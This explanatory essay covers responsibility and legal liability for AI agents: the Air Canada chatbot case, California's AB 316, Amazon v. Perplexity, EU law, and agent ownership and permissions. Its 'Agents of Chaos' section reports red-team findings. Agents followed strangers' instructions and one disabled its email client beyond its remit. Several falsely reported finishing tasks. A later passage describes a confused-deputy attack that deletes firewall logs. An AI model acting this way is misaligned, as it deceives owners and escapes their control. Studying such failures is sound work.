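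Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. The plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later identified systemic problems, but wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

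Elish says plainly that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she argues that they received a disproportionate share of the blame. Designers, managers and regulators had shaped what the operators could see and do, yet public accounts focused on the people in the control room. Testing her argument in a new case requires working out how much control each person had, which brings back the problem of many hands. Elish also chose well-known accidents to illustrate the idea, so her cases show how blame can be misplaced but not how often it is.

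In the best-known case involving AI, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Writing before the driver knew whether she would be charged, Elish used the case to ask who is to blame when a driverless car kills someone.

Only the driver was held criminally responsible. In 2019, prosecutors said they had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber had reached a civil settlement with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

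The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, divided the fault more widely. It said the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, but it also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against the inattention that comes from monitoring a machine that usually works. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

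The case therefore fits Elish's idea only in part. The driver could have braked if she had been watching, so it was not unfair to blame her. But the only person convicted was the one with the least say over the car's design, its braking and the way Uber staffed its tests. An employee who approves refunds after reading an agent's summary is in a similar position, because someone else decided what the summary contains and how much time the employee has to read it.

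### Replies to the gap

The most direct reply to Matthias is that people made the important decisions. An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, argues that attributing a failure to a system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from the human decisions about its training, permissions and deployment. The matplotlib operator, for instance, decided that the agent could publish without review. But this reply often leaves many candidates for blame. Several companies may share the work of training a commercial agent, setting its permissions and deploying it, so an investigator can still face Thompson's problem.

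In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology has created a responsibility gap. He treats moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technologies, whereas Matthias ties it tightly to control. Much of their disagreement is about what responsibility is, so no discovery about how machines behave would settle it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that both sides have treated several problems as one. They distinguish four gaps:

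- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame because everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. This is the gap that Matthias described.
- **Moral accountability:** people cannot explain their decisions to one another, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient why a diagnostic system reached its result.
- **Public accountability:** citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. In some US states, private contractors could not or would not explain errors in the software that allocated welfare benefits.
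- **Active responsibility:** people who design or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out.

Only the first of the four gaps is about blame. The OpenAI case looks more like the fourth, because staff could have stopped the evaluation but did not grasp how serious the warnings were. The gaps also have different causes, some of them older than AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and corporations had long produced culpability gaps before machine learning.

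Some philosophers accept that a culpability gap exists but do not find it troubling. Simpson and Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI to bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse without anyone being to blame, and society tolerates this if the builders took all reasonable precautions and kept the risk to each person as low as they could. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas its meaning for AI is disputed. John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some gaps are welcome because they can relieve people of the burden of choices that have no good answer. This may apply to some medical or military decisions, but hardly to a retailer's decision about a refund.

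### Agents that obeyed strangers

All these arguments assume that we know whose agent it was. *Agents of Chaos* describes an experiment that shows problems with the obvious rule in that case, which is to hold the owner responsible, as people often do with dogs.

The researchers set up agents using OpenClaw, the program behind the matplotlib agent. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own isolated virtual machine, an email account and access to a Discord server, and could keep memories between conversations. The researchers did not restrict the agents' tools, and let the agents run commands on their machines and edit their own operating instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

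The study defines the owner as the person who configured the agent, had administrative control over it and could change or revoke its permissions. The provider is the organisation that supplied the model. Anyone else who dealt with the agent is a non-owner and has no administrative authority.

The agents repeatedly failed to respect these distinctions. In some of the eleven case studies, agents followed non-owners' instructions, disclosed sensitive information or were vulnerable to someone posing as the owner. In a case about confidentiality, an agent that had no tool for deleting an email disabled its whole email client without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise, which would have misled an owner who relied on their reports. The agents did resist some attacks. For example,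 one refused to help fake the sender of an email, and another rejected an attempt at manipulation.

When an agent obeys a stranger, at least three parties have contributed. The stranger gave the instruction, perhaps dishonestly. The owner gave the agent powerful tools and let other people talk to it. The provider trained a model that did not reliably distinguish a familiar display name from real authority. Putting all the blame on the owner would be unfair, since they may not have known about the conversation. But the owner is still the natural person to ask for an explanation, because only the owner could have narrowed the agent's permissions beforehand and can revoke them afterwards.

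The experiment is a limited guide to ordinary deployments. Its participants were trying to break the agents, and the study gives no failure rate because, as the researchers note, one example is enough to demonstrate a vulnerability. A careful company would also restrict an agent's tools more tightly. But ownership was simpler in the experiment than it often is, since one person configured and controlled each agent. At the retailer, the person who wrote the agent's instructions, the person who granted its permissions and the person who can switch it off might work in three departments.

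### Blame and the duty to answer

Blame depends on what people did and knew, so nobody can assign it before an investigation. Several people may share it, or nobody may deserve it. But an organisation can decide in advance who must answer for the agent's actions.

Thompson proposes something close to this, which he calls prospective design responsibility. An organisation names particular people to monitor how it is set up and to make or recommend changes. If a disaster follows because they neglected this work, it is clear who is to blame for the neglect, even if many people contributed to the disaster. Thompson still wants investigators to look for individual fault. He cites critics of the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which declined to blame individuals, and argues that investigators need to separate personal errors from structural defects to know what to fix.

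Thompson requires the people named to be independent enough to resist pressure and to know the organisation well. These match his conditions for personal responsibility, since someone who acts under compulsion or in ignorance has an excuse. The two conditions also conflict, because the people who know most about an organisation tend to depend on it. Thompson adds that organisations need to create posts for the new duty, not just write it into existing job descriptions. He notes that this increases the number of people involved.

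It can be fair to make someone answerable in advance for an agent they cannot fully predict, though Matthias's first premise might suggest otherwise. They can explain why the agent had certain permissions, who was supposed to check its work and what will change after a mistake, even if they did not predict the mistake. It would be unfair to blame them for whatever the agent does, but the consequences need not be a punishment. An owner who took reasonable care might be ordered to change the agent's limits or suspend it, while the company compensates the customer.

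A more practical danger is that the organisation appoints someone who becomes its moral crumple zone. If the retailer names a junior manager who cannot change the £100 limit, read the agent's records or switch the agent off, that manager will take the blame for other people's decisions. The organisation can apply Elish's comparison between control and blame on the day it appoints someone, by checking whether the person's powers match what they will have to answer for.

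Suppose the manager does have those powers when the agent pays out the £180. An investigation may find that the engineer and the approving employee were both careless, or that everyone took reasonable care. In either case, the manager has to explain to the finance director what happened and put it right.

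## Whom does the law hold responsible?

The retailer can choose which manager explains the £180 refund to the finance director, but if a customer sues, a court decides who pays. Few laws mention AI agents, so courts have mostly applied older rules about promises, carelessness, employees and defective products. One of the first tests of how these rules apply to AI was a dispute over an airline's chatbot.

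### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the family. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) records that the chatbot said a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt paid full price in both directions and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused a partial refund.

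Air Canada argued before the tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Later accounts often present Rivers's wording as the airline's own. Rivers called the submission remarkable and wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

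Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation. Such a claim requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care, that it carelessly gave untrue or misleading information, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have followed the link. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

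Rivers had little evidence for finding Air Canada careless. The airline had not told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so Rivers had no evidence of how it was built or tested. The decision relies mainly on the contradiction between the chatbot and the policy page. If other tribunals reason this way, a company that brings no evidence of care will usually lose when its chatbot is wrong.

The airline lost on two more points because it did not produce evidence. Its defence based on contract terms failed because it did not provide the terms. It also gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure of about C$380 each way. The order came to C$812.02, which was C$20 too low because of two addition errors in the decision. Of that total, C$650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

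*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a weak precedent. Tribunal member Rivers decided it on written submissions, with an employee representing the airline, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal said in another dispute that its earlier decisions were persuasive but not binding. Hedley (2024), in a note for legal scholars also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The case also involved a chatbot that only gave information and did not pay, delete or book anything.

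A more senior court has since reached a similar result about AI-written text. On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for false claims linking two publishers to scams. The claims appeared in AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Google argued that users could check the sources and, according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), that people generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments.

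### The defence that California removed

Under California's civil code, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 316, the bill that added this rule, became law on 13 October 2025, according to the text from the California Legislature, and took effect in January 2026.

*Civil Code section 1714.46*, as published by Public.Law, still allows the defendant to raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and to show that another person or company was at fault. An affirmative defence is a reason for escaping liability that the defendant has to raise and prove.

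The second part of the law responds to an objection from the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) quotes their concern that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence it allowed. According to the same analysis, no defendant was known to have won by blaming an autonomous system. Its only example of an attempt is Air Canada, and it quotes the phrase "separate legal entity" from a press report as if the airline had used it.

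The amendment leaves courts with a difficult distinction to make. In *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected the bill to matter most where an AI system did something that its owner did not want and that nobody could trace to a design choice. It quoted another committee's view that the bill would stop defendants from arguing that the AI's actions were unforeseeable. The final law expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. A company therefore may not defend itself by claiming that its agent acted on its own, but it may try to prove that no reasonable company would have expected what the agent did, which is close to Matthias's argument about the learning lift.

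AB 316 does not make anyone liable by itself. The person suing still has to establish a claim such as negligence.

### Agency and negligence

In US law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that an agent can bind the principal through actual authority, which comes from what the principal told or allowed the agent to do, or through apparent authority, which comes from what the principal led outsiders to believe. For example, if a shop has given customers good reason to think that its assistants may grant discounts, an assistant can bind the shop to one even if the manager has privately banned them.

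The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as legal agents. The E-SIGN Act of 2000, a federal statute on electronic signatures, takes a similar approach to contracts. Using an "electronic agent" without human review does not invalidate a contract, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Baker McKenzie notes that the statute leaves courts to decide when an action is attributable.

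Employers are also liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them carefully. Courts could extend this rule, called vicarious liability, to AI agents, but it normally applies only when the employee has done something wrongful. An agent has no legal duties to breach, so a court would need a substitute test, perhaps whether a human employee who did the same thing would have been careless.

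Negligence avoids this difficulty by examining the company's own conduct. The claimant has to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm. A company breaches its duty when it creates an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm, so the claim usually depends on permissions, testing and supervision. Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* warns that jurors may treat even unexpected conduct by an AI system as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards. If so, the foreseeability defence that California preserved may protect companies less in jury trials than its wording suggests.

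Suppliers may also face claims. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed a job applicant to sue Workday, a maker of recruitment software, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent when its software screened applicants. In 2025 the court let the age-discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants too. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated.

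On 25 September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, concluded that consumer-protection liability extends to what a company's agents do. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, points out that Ferguson's remarks are not law and that he has also defended suppliers. In a 2024 dissent, Ferguson argued that the maker of a writing tool was not liable for fake reviews unless it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use the tool unlawfully.

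### Amazon v. Perplexity

An American appeal court has now considered software that takes actions as well as producing text. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots of what the user sees to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. The user's own browser then communicates with the shop. Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

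Amazon sued Perplexity over its AI assistant in November 2025, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. A district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon's site during the case, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, lifted that order on 4 August 2026. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Perplexity's servers had never contacted Amazon's, and the court reasoned that "whoever" means a person and that the assistant is a tool, so the user had accessed Amazon's computers (Ropes & Gray, 2026).

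On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw reported. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and the result depended on how Perplexity had built its product. A court might rule differently on an agent that contacts other people's systems from its developer's own servers. Amazon is still free to enforce its terms of service as a contract.

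Like Rivers in the Air Canada case, the judges refused to treat software as a legal actor, but they attributed its actions to the person using it rather than the company that supplied it. This could be hard on users, and the court itself worried that Amazon's reading of the Act might expose people to criminal liability merely for browsing with an AI tool. If the gym incident had happened in California with an assistant built like Comet, the same reasoning would attribute the assistant's actions to the member who asked for a class. That member did not intend to change anyone's place on a waiting list, so under a law that punishes only intentional access, quite possibly nobody would be liable.

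### Provider and deployer in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for choosing job applicants, judging whether people are creditworthy and deciding on public benefits. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, document and test it, design it so that people can oversee it, and put it through a conformity assessment before it goes on the market. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system in use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Both must keep logs.

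A deployer or other company takes on the provider's duties if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

A refund agent is not normally high-risk. But if the retailer operates in the EU and reuses its customer-service agent to decide which shoppers are creditworthy enough to pay by instalments, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because the supplier never intended this use. The retailer then has documentation and testing duties that it may struggle to meet. A new instruction and access to some financial data might be enough to change the agent's use in this way.

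Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover. It did not postpone the general duty to design systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. That duty has applied since August 2026 and would cover the refund agent unless it was already obvious that the agent was an AI.

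Two roles may be too few to assign responsibility for an agent. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of thirty experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) argue that duties attached to particular roles do not fit neatly onto a workflow that combines one company's model with other companies' tools, memory and sub-agents. A deployer's supervisor may see only the final output, while another company holds the logs that would explain it. The Act also enforces its duties mainly through fines and gives an injured person no right to compensation.

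### Compensation for defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive deals with compensation and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products. The revised directive makes clear that software, including AI systems, is a product, whether it comes on a device or over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt unless it is supplied commercially.

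Liability under the directive does not depend on fault. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider any ability it has to keep learning after release, so manufacturers must account for such learning.

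The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for property or data they use professionally, so PocketOS could not have used the directive to recover the value of its lost database. The directive also does not cover purely financial loss, such as the extra money Moffatt paid for tickets.

A claimant rarely knows what happened inside a complicated product. If the claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

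- the defendant does not disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use

The court must also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

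The disclosure rule resembles the outcome in the Air Canada case, where the airline lost the argument over the fare because it produced no evidence. But the rule covers only evidence that the defendant has. With an agent, the defendant may be the manufacturer, while the deployer holds the records of what the agent did.

### What a contract can and cannot move

Suppliers and deployers can agree who bears a loss. The supplier may give an indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses, and will usually want to cap the total. Suppose the retailer pays its supplier £24,000 a year and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. If a fault in the agent means the retailer must pay its customers £60,000, the retailer can recover at most £24,000 from the supplier and bears at least £36,000 itself.

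The customers did not sign that contract, so it does not reduce what the retailer owes them. Even an unlimited indemnity only gives the retailer a claim against the supplier. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the retailer still owes its customers the full £60,000.

Companies sometimes try to limit their liability to customers through terms and conditions, but under the Product Liability Directive, no contract can exclude or limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. The directive does let companies reallocate the cost of compensation among themselves afterwards. For example, a manufacturer may agree not to seek reimbursement from a very small firm that supplied a defective software component, but this does not affect the injured person's claim.

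Contracts can also create duties to outsiders. LinkedIn could not use the hacking law to stop the data company hiQ from collecting public profiles, but a court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. According to Ropes & Gray, the dispute ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. A company whose agent uses other people's websites may therefore owe money under terms that no employee has read.

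### The refund again

When the agent wrongly pays £180, only the retailer loses money. The AI Act does not settle who bears this loss, and the Product Liability Directive does not help because the retailer is a company and its loss is purely financial. English law generally lets someone who pays by mistake recover the money, though a customer who has innocently spent it may have a defence. A customer who lied about the order is in a much weaker position.

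The retailer could instead pursue its supplier under their contract. If both companies were in California, AB 316 would prevent the supplier from arguing in its defence that the agent had acted autonomously. The supplier could still argue that the retailer's engineer had set the £100 limit wrongly, which the law expressly permits.

The result changes if the agent has only promised the £180 and the customer, relying on the promise, has given up a chance to sell the goods elsewhere. The £100 limit restricts the agent's actual authority, but the customer does not know about it and is dealing with a service the retailer set up to grant refunds. The retailer would probably have to pay, either under American principles of apparent authority or by Rivers's reasoning about the chatbot.

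Suppose a retailer's AI agent refuses a refund that consumer law requires for faulty goods. The retailer still owes the money, no matter how carefully it chose and tested the agent, because the law places the duty to refund on the retailer. The customer does not need to prove negligence, or even know that an agent was involved.

In a more serious variation, the retailer sells digital photo frames and stores its customers' pictures online. While handling one customer's return, the agent closes the wrong account and deletes the family photographs of another customer, who is in the EU. That customer can claim against the retailer under their contract, or for negligence if the retailer let the agent delete accounts without confirmation or a backup. The EU's data-protection law also requires the retailer to be able to show that it handled personal data properly.

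If the agent went into service after 9 December 2026, the customer might also claim against its manufacturer without proving fault. If the retailer built the agent for its own use, the retailer is the manufacturer. Deleting a stranger's account looks like an obvious malfunction, so a court would presume that the agent was defective. An outside manufacturer might rebut that presumption by showing that the agent worked properly and that the retailer had mixed up its customer records. Even if the customer wins, the compensation may be small, since family photographs have little market value and national law determines whether distress can be compensated. A customer who has kept copies of the photographs may have no loss to claim.

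### Should liability be strict?

Liability is strict when the person who caused the harm must pay even if they took reasonable care. The Assembly committee's traditional examples include certain products, dangerous animals and abnormally dangerous activities. TechNet opposed AB 316 partly because it feared the bill would impose strict liability for any harm associated with AI, encourage frivolous lawsuits and hold back innovation. The committee replied that the bill left the grounds of liability unchanged, which was a fair answer about the bill but did not address whether strict liability for agents would be a good idea.

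In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents pose to third parties. Under negligence, a victim gets no compensation when everyone was careful, so the responsibility gap leaves the victim to bear the financial loss.

American judges often describe reasonable care by a formula from Judge Learned Hand, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose the retailer's agent would wrongly delete ten customers' photographs a year, and each loss is worth £500. A confirmation step that costs £2,000 a year and prevents eight of the ten deletions would save customers £4,000, so the retailer would be negligent without it. Preventing the last two deletions would cost another £3,000 and save only £1,000, so reasonable care would not require it.

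The two remaining customers bear their £1,000 loss under negligence, whereas the retailer compensates them under strict liability. Strict liability still gives the retailer no financial reason to buy the £3,000 precaution, but it may change whether the retailer uses the agent at all. If the agent saves only £500 a year after the cost of the confirmation step, the retailer will keep it under negligence but drop it under strict liability, because compensating the customers would cost more than the agent saves. The economist Steven Shavell made the general point in 1980 that negligence encourages people to be careful but gives them no reason to do less of something that stays dangerous when done carefully.

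Strict liability would also spare victims from having to prove what a reasonable deployer would have done, which is hard when the deployer and its suppliers hold most of the evidence. The EU's presumptions of defect partly address this problem. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.

Opponents of strict liability have stronger arguments than the general complaint about innovation, including the difficulty of deciding who should pay. If the deployer always pays, a provider whose model follows strangers' instructions has less reason to improve it, unless deployers can recover the cost. If the provider always pays, it must cover the harm even when a customer gave the agent a password that let it do serious damage. Victims can often take precautions too. PocketOS had no recent backup outside Railway,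 and full compensation in every such case would give companies less reason to keep backups. Courts can reduce an award when the victim was careless, but they then have to examine fault, which strict liability otherwise avoids.

Strict product liability does not remove the need to decide what went wrong either. In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed product-liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot to proceed, but only to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. A claim under the EU directive also requires a defect. If a careful manufacturer has told deployers that its agent mishandles one return in a thousand, it is unclear whether one such mistake shows that the agent is defective.

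The dispute matters most to people who have no contract with the assistant's maker or user, such as the gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list. In California, AB 316 would stop the defendants from blaming the assistant, but the customer would still have to prove that one of them had been careless. Customers with a contract are least affected, because the retailer owes them a refund for faulty goods even if it was careful.

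## What does it take to own an agent?

The law decides which company must pay for an agent's mistake, but it largely leaves the company to choose who inside it will answer for the agent. Elish's comparison between control and blame offers a test for that choice, because a person can fairly answer only for what they have the power to affect. An accountable owner therefore needs to be able to:

- set the agent's purpose and refuse new uses for it
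- limit its permissions
- accept the risk that remains after the safeguards, or refuse to
- order changes from the engineers and the supplier
- retire the agent

At the retailer, setting the purpose includes refusing when marketing wants the refund agent to hand out discounts. Accepting risk requires an estimate of the likely loss. IMDA points out that some risk always remains, and that the organisation has to decide whether it can tolerate it. Suppose the agent pays 2,000 refunds a month, averaging £40, and tests suggest that one in 200 is wrong. The expected loss is ten refunds, or £400 a month, which a head of customer service could accept within the department's budget. A fault that made the agent refund every order could cost far more, so either someone more senior must accept that risk or the agent needs a limit that prevents such a loss.

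The owner should be able to tighten a limit immediately and without anyone else's approval, but loosening one can wait until a second person agrees, since the delay only inconveniences the retailer.

### The manager, the builder or the user

In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US (the Five Eyes intelligence partnership) published joint guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It tells organisations to define in their policies who owns the risk, but does not specify which employee should own it. The obvious candidates are the manager whose work the agent does, the person who built it and the user who started it.

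The builder knows how the agent works and can repair it fastest, but may lack the authority to accept its risks. Microsoft (2026), in a post on ten common risks, describes a support worker who builds a help-desk agent and connects it to a company database. The worker decides alone that the agent needs no authentication, since only colleagues will use it. A support worker has no authority to accept that risk on behalf of everyone whose data is in the database. Builders also move on to other projects, and few people are good judges of their own work.

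The user knows what they asked for and should answer for that request and anything they approved, but they usually did not choose the agent's tools or limits. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for agent identities, separates ownership, which ties an agent to the person responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. A user can delegate a task to an agent they don't own. For example, a customer starts the refund agent, but nobody would make the customer its owner.

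The business manager is the best choice of the three. The manager knows what the agent is for and has a budget to cover its mistakes, and its purpose, risk and retirement are business decisions. A manager who doesn't understand the agent's permissions can still limit them and order changes by instructing an engineer, but an engineer cannot make up for a lack of business authority in the same way. The manager may accept too much risk because the agent saves the department money, which is a reason to have somebody else check the risk. In a case study that IMDA published, a "use case owner" at PwC Singapore answers for the responsible use of a report-drafting system, while a separate team advises on its risks.

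Microsoft makes a similar division in Entra Agent ID, its product for managing agents' identities, but its terms are confusing. An "owner" there is an optional technical administrator. The "sponsor" is the business representative who answers for the agent's purpose, and every new agent identity must have one. Sponsors can disable an agent but cannot change its settings. They also cannot switch it back on, according to *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation. The sponsor role suits an accountable owner quite well, provided the company also requires its engineers to carry out the sponsor's instructions.

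Microsoft's default is less helpful. A user who creates an agent through an application without naming a sponsor becomes its sponsor, so the builder may end up in that role if the company does not think about ownership. An agent can have up to 100 sponsors, including up to five groups, and every member of a group has a sponsor's powers. A group provides cover during holidays, but each member can assume that another is watching the agent. IMDA likewise lets an organisation tie an agent to a department. One named person still needs to answer for the agent, with the group as a backup.

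### An identity for each agent

An owner cannot limit or stop an agent if other systems cannot tell it apart from its users. If the refund agent logs in with an employee's password, the payment system records that the employee paid the refund. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 whitepaper by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, reports that logs often do not show whether an action was taken by an agent or by the user it acts for.

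IMDA recommends giving every agent a unique identity that it can prove cryptographically, usually with a key that only it holds. It also recommends tying this identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A supervising agent cannot be held accountable, so that option works only if records link it to a person.

The organisation should also record on whose behalf the agent acts. When an employee asks the refund agent to look up an order, the agent acts for that employee, and the token it presents to the order system should name both the employee and the agent. When the agent pays a refund overnight under the returns policy, it acts for the retailer, and there may be no employee to name.

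A central registry then lists every agent with its owner and permissions. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance practitioners, and nearly all agreed that companies need such a list. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells governance software, but the need is plausible because some companies now have thousands of agents, many of them made by employees without technical training.

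A registry that depends on people remembering to fill it in will miss the agents that nobody is looking after. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent or key that is not listed. Employees then have to register an agent before it can do anything useful.

### Narrow permissions that expire

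An agent should have only the permissions its task requires, and only while the task lasts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a token that specifies the person the agent acts for, the task, the tools, the budget and an expiry time. The Five Eyes agencies also want organisations to check permissions at each request, because an agent that checks only when it starts can keep using a permission after it has been withdrawn.

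IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. For an agent that acts on a user's behalf, the rule amounts to an intersection:

allowed actions = what the agent may do ∩ what the user may do ∩ what the task needs

If an employee who may see only orders uses the refund agent, the agent should read only orders for that employee, even if it can also read bank details. When the agent acts for the retailer, its permissions should not exceed the authority of the person who sets them. For example, a manager who may approve refunds up to £50 cannot authorise the agent to pay £100.

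Many agents break this rule because they run with their creator's permissions. An AI governance specialist in healthcare told Elsayed and Jones that someone with access to patients' health records could create an agent and share it with a colleague who has no such access. The colleague could then get the records by asking the agent. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy. The Five Eyes guidance gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and has permission to write to any file. An insider who isn't allowed to delete the firewall logs asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them.

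A limit on each action does not limit the total. If a fault led the refund agent to pay 400 undeserved refunds of £90 over a weekend, the retailer would lose £36,000 without a single payment above £100. A daily cap of £4,000 would limit the loss to £8,000. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that checks both kinds of limit before each transaction against the organisation's current record of who may authorise what.

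### Authenticated delegation

These measures work best inside one company, which controls the agent, the registry and the systems the agent uses. An outside business, such as an airline that receives a booking from an agent, has no access to that registry. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way for the agent to prove its authority to outsiders. It extends OpenID Connect and OAuth 2.0, the standards that let people sign in to one website with an account from another, or let a calendar app read their travel bookings. It has four steps:

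1. The user signs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a signed token confirming who the user is.
2. The user registers the agent with the provider. The agent gets its own ID token, which can also describe its capabilities and limitations.
3. The user signs a delegation token, which refers to both ID tokens and states what the agent may do and when its authority expires.
4. The agent presents its credentials to the airline, which verifies them and allows only what the delegation token covers.

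The airline can now confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for and what that person has permitted.

A valid token shows that an action was within the agent's authority, but it cannot confirm that the person wants a particular booking. Many bad decisions are within an agent's authority. If the refund agent's token carried the £100 limit, a payment service could refuse to pay £180 without approval, but it would still pay £80 for goods returned too late.

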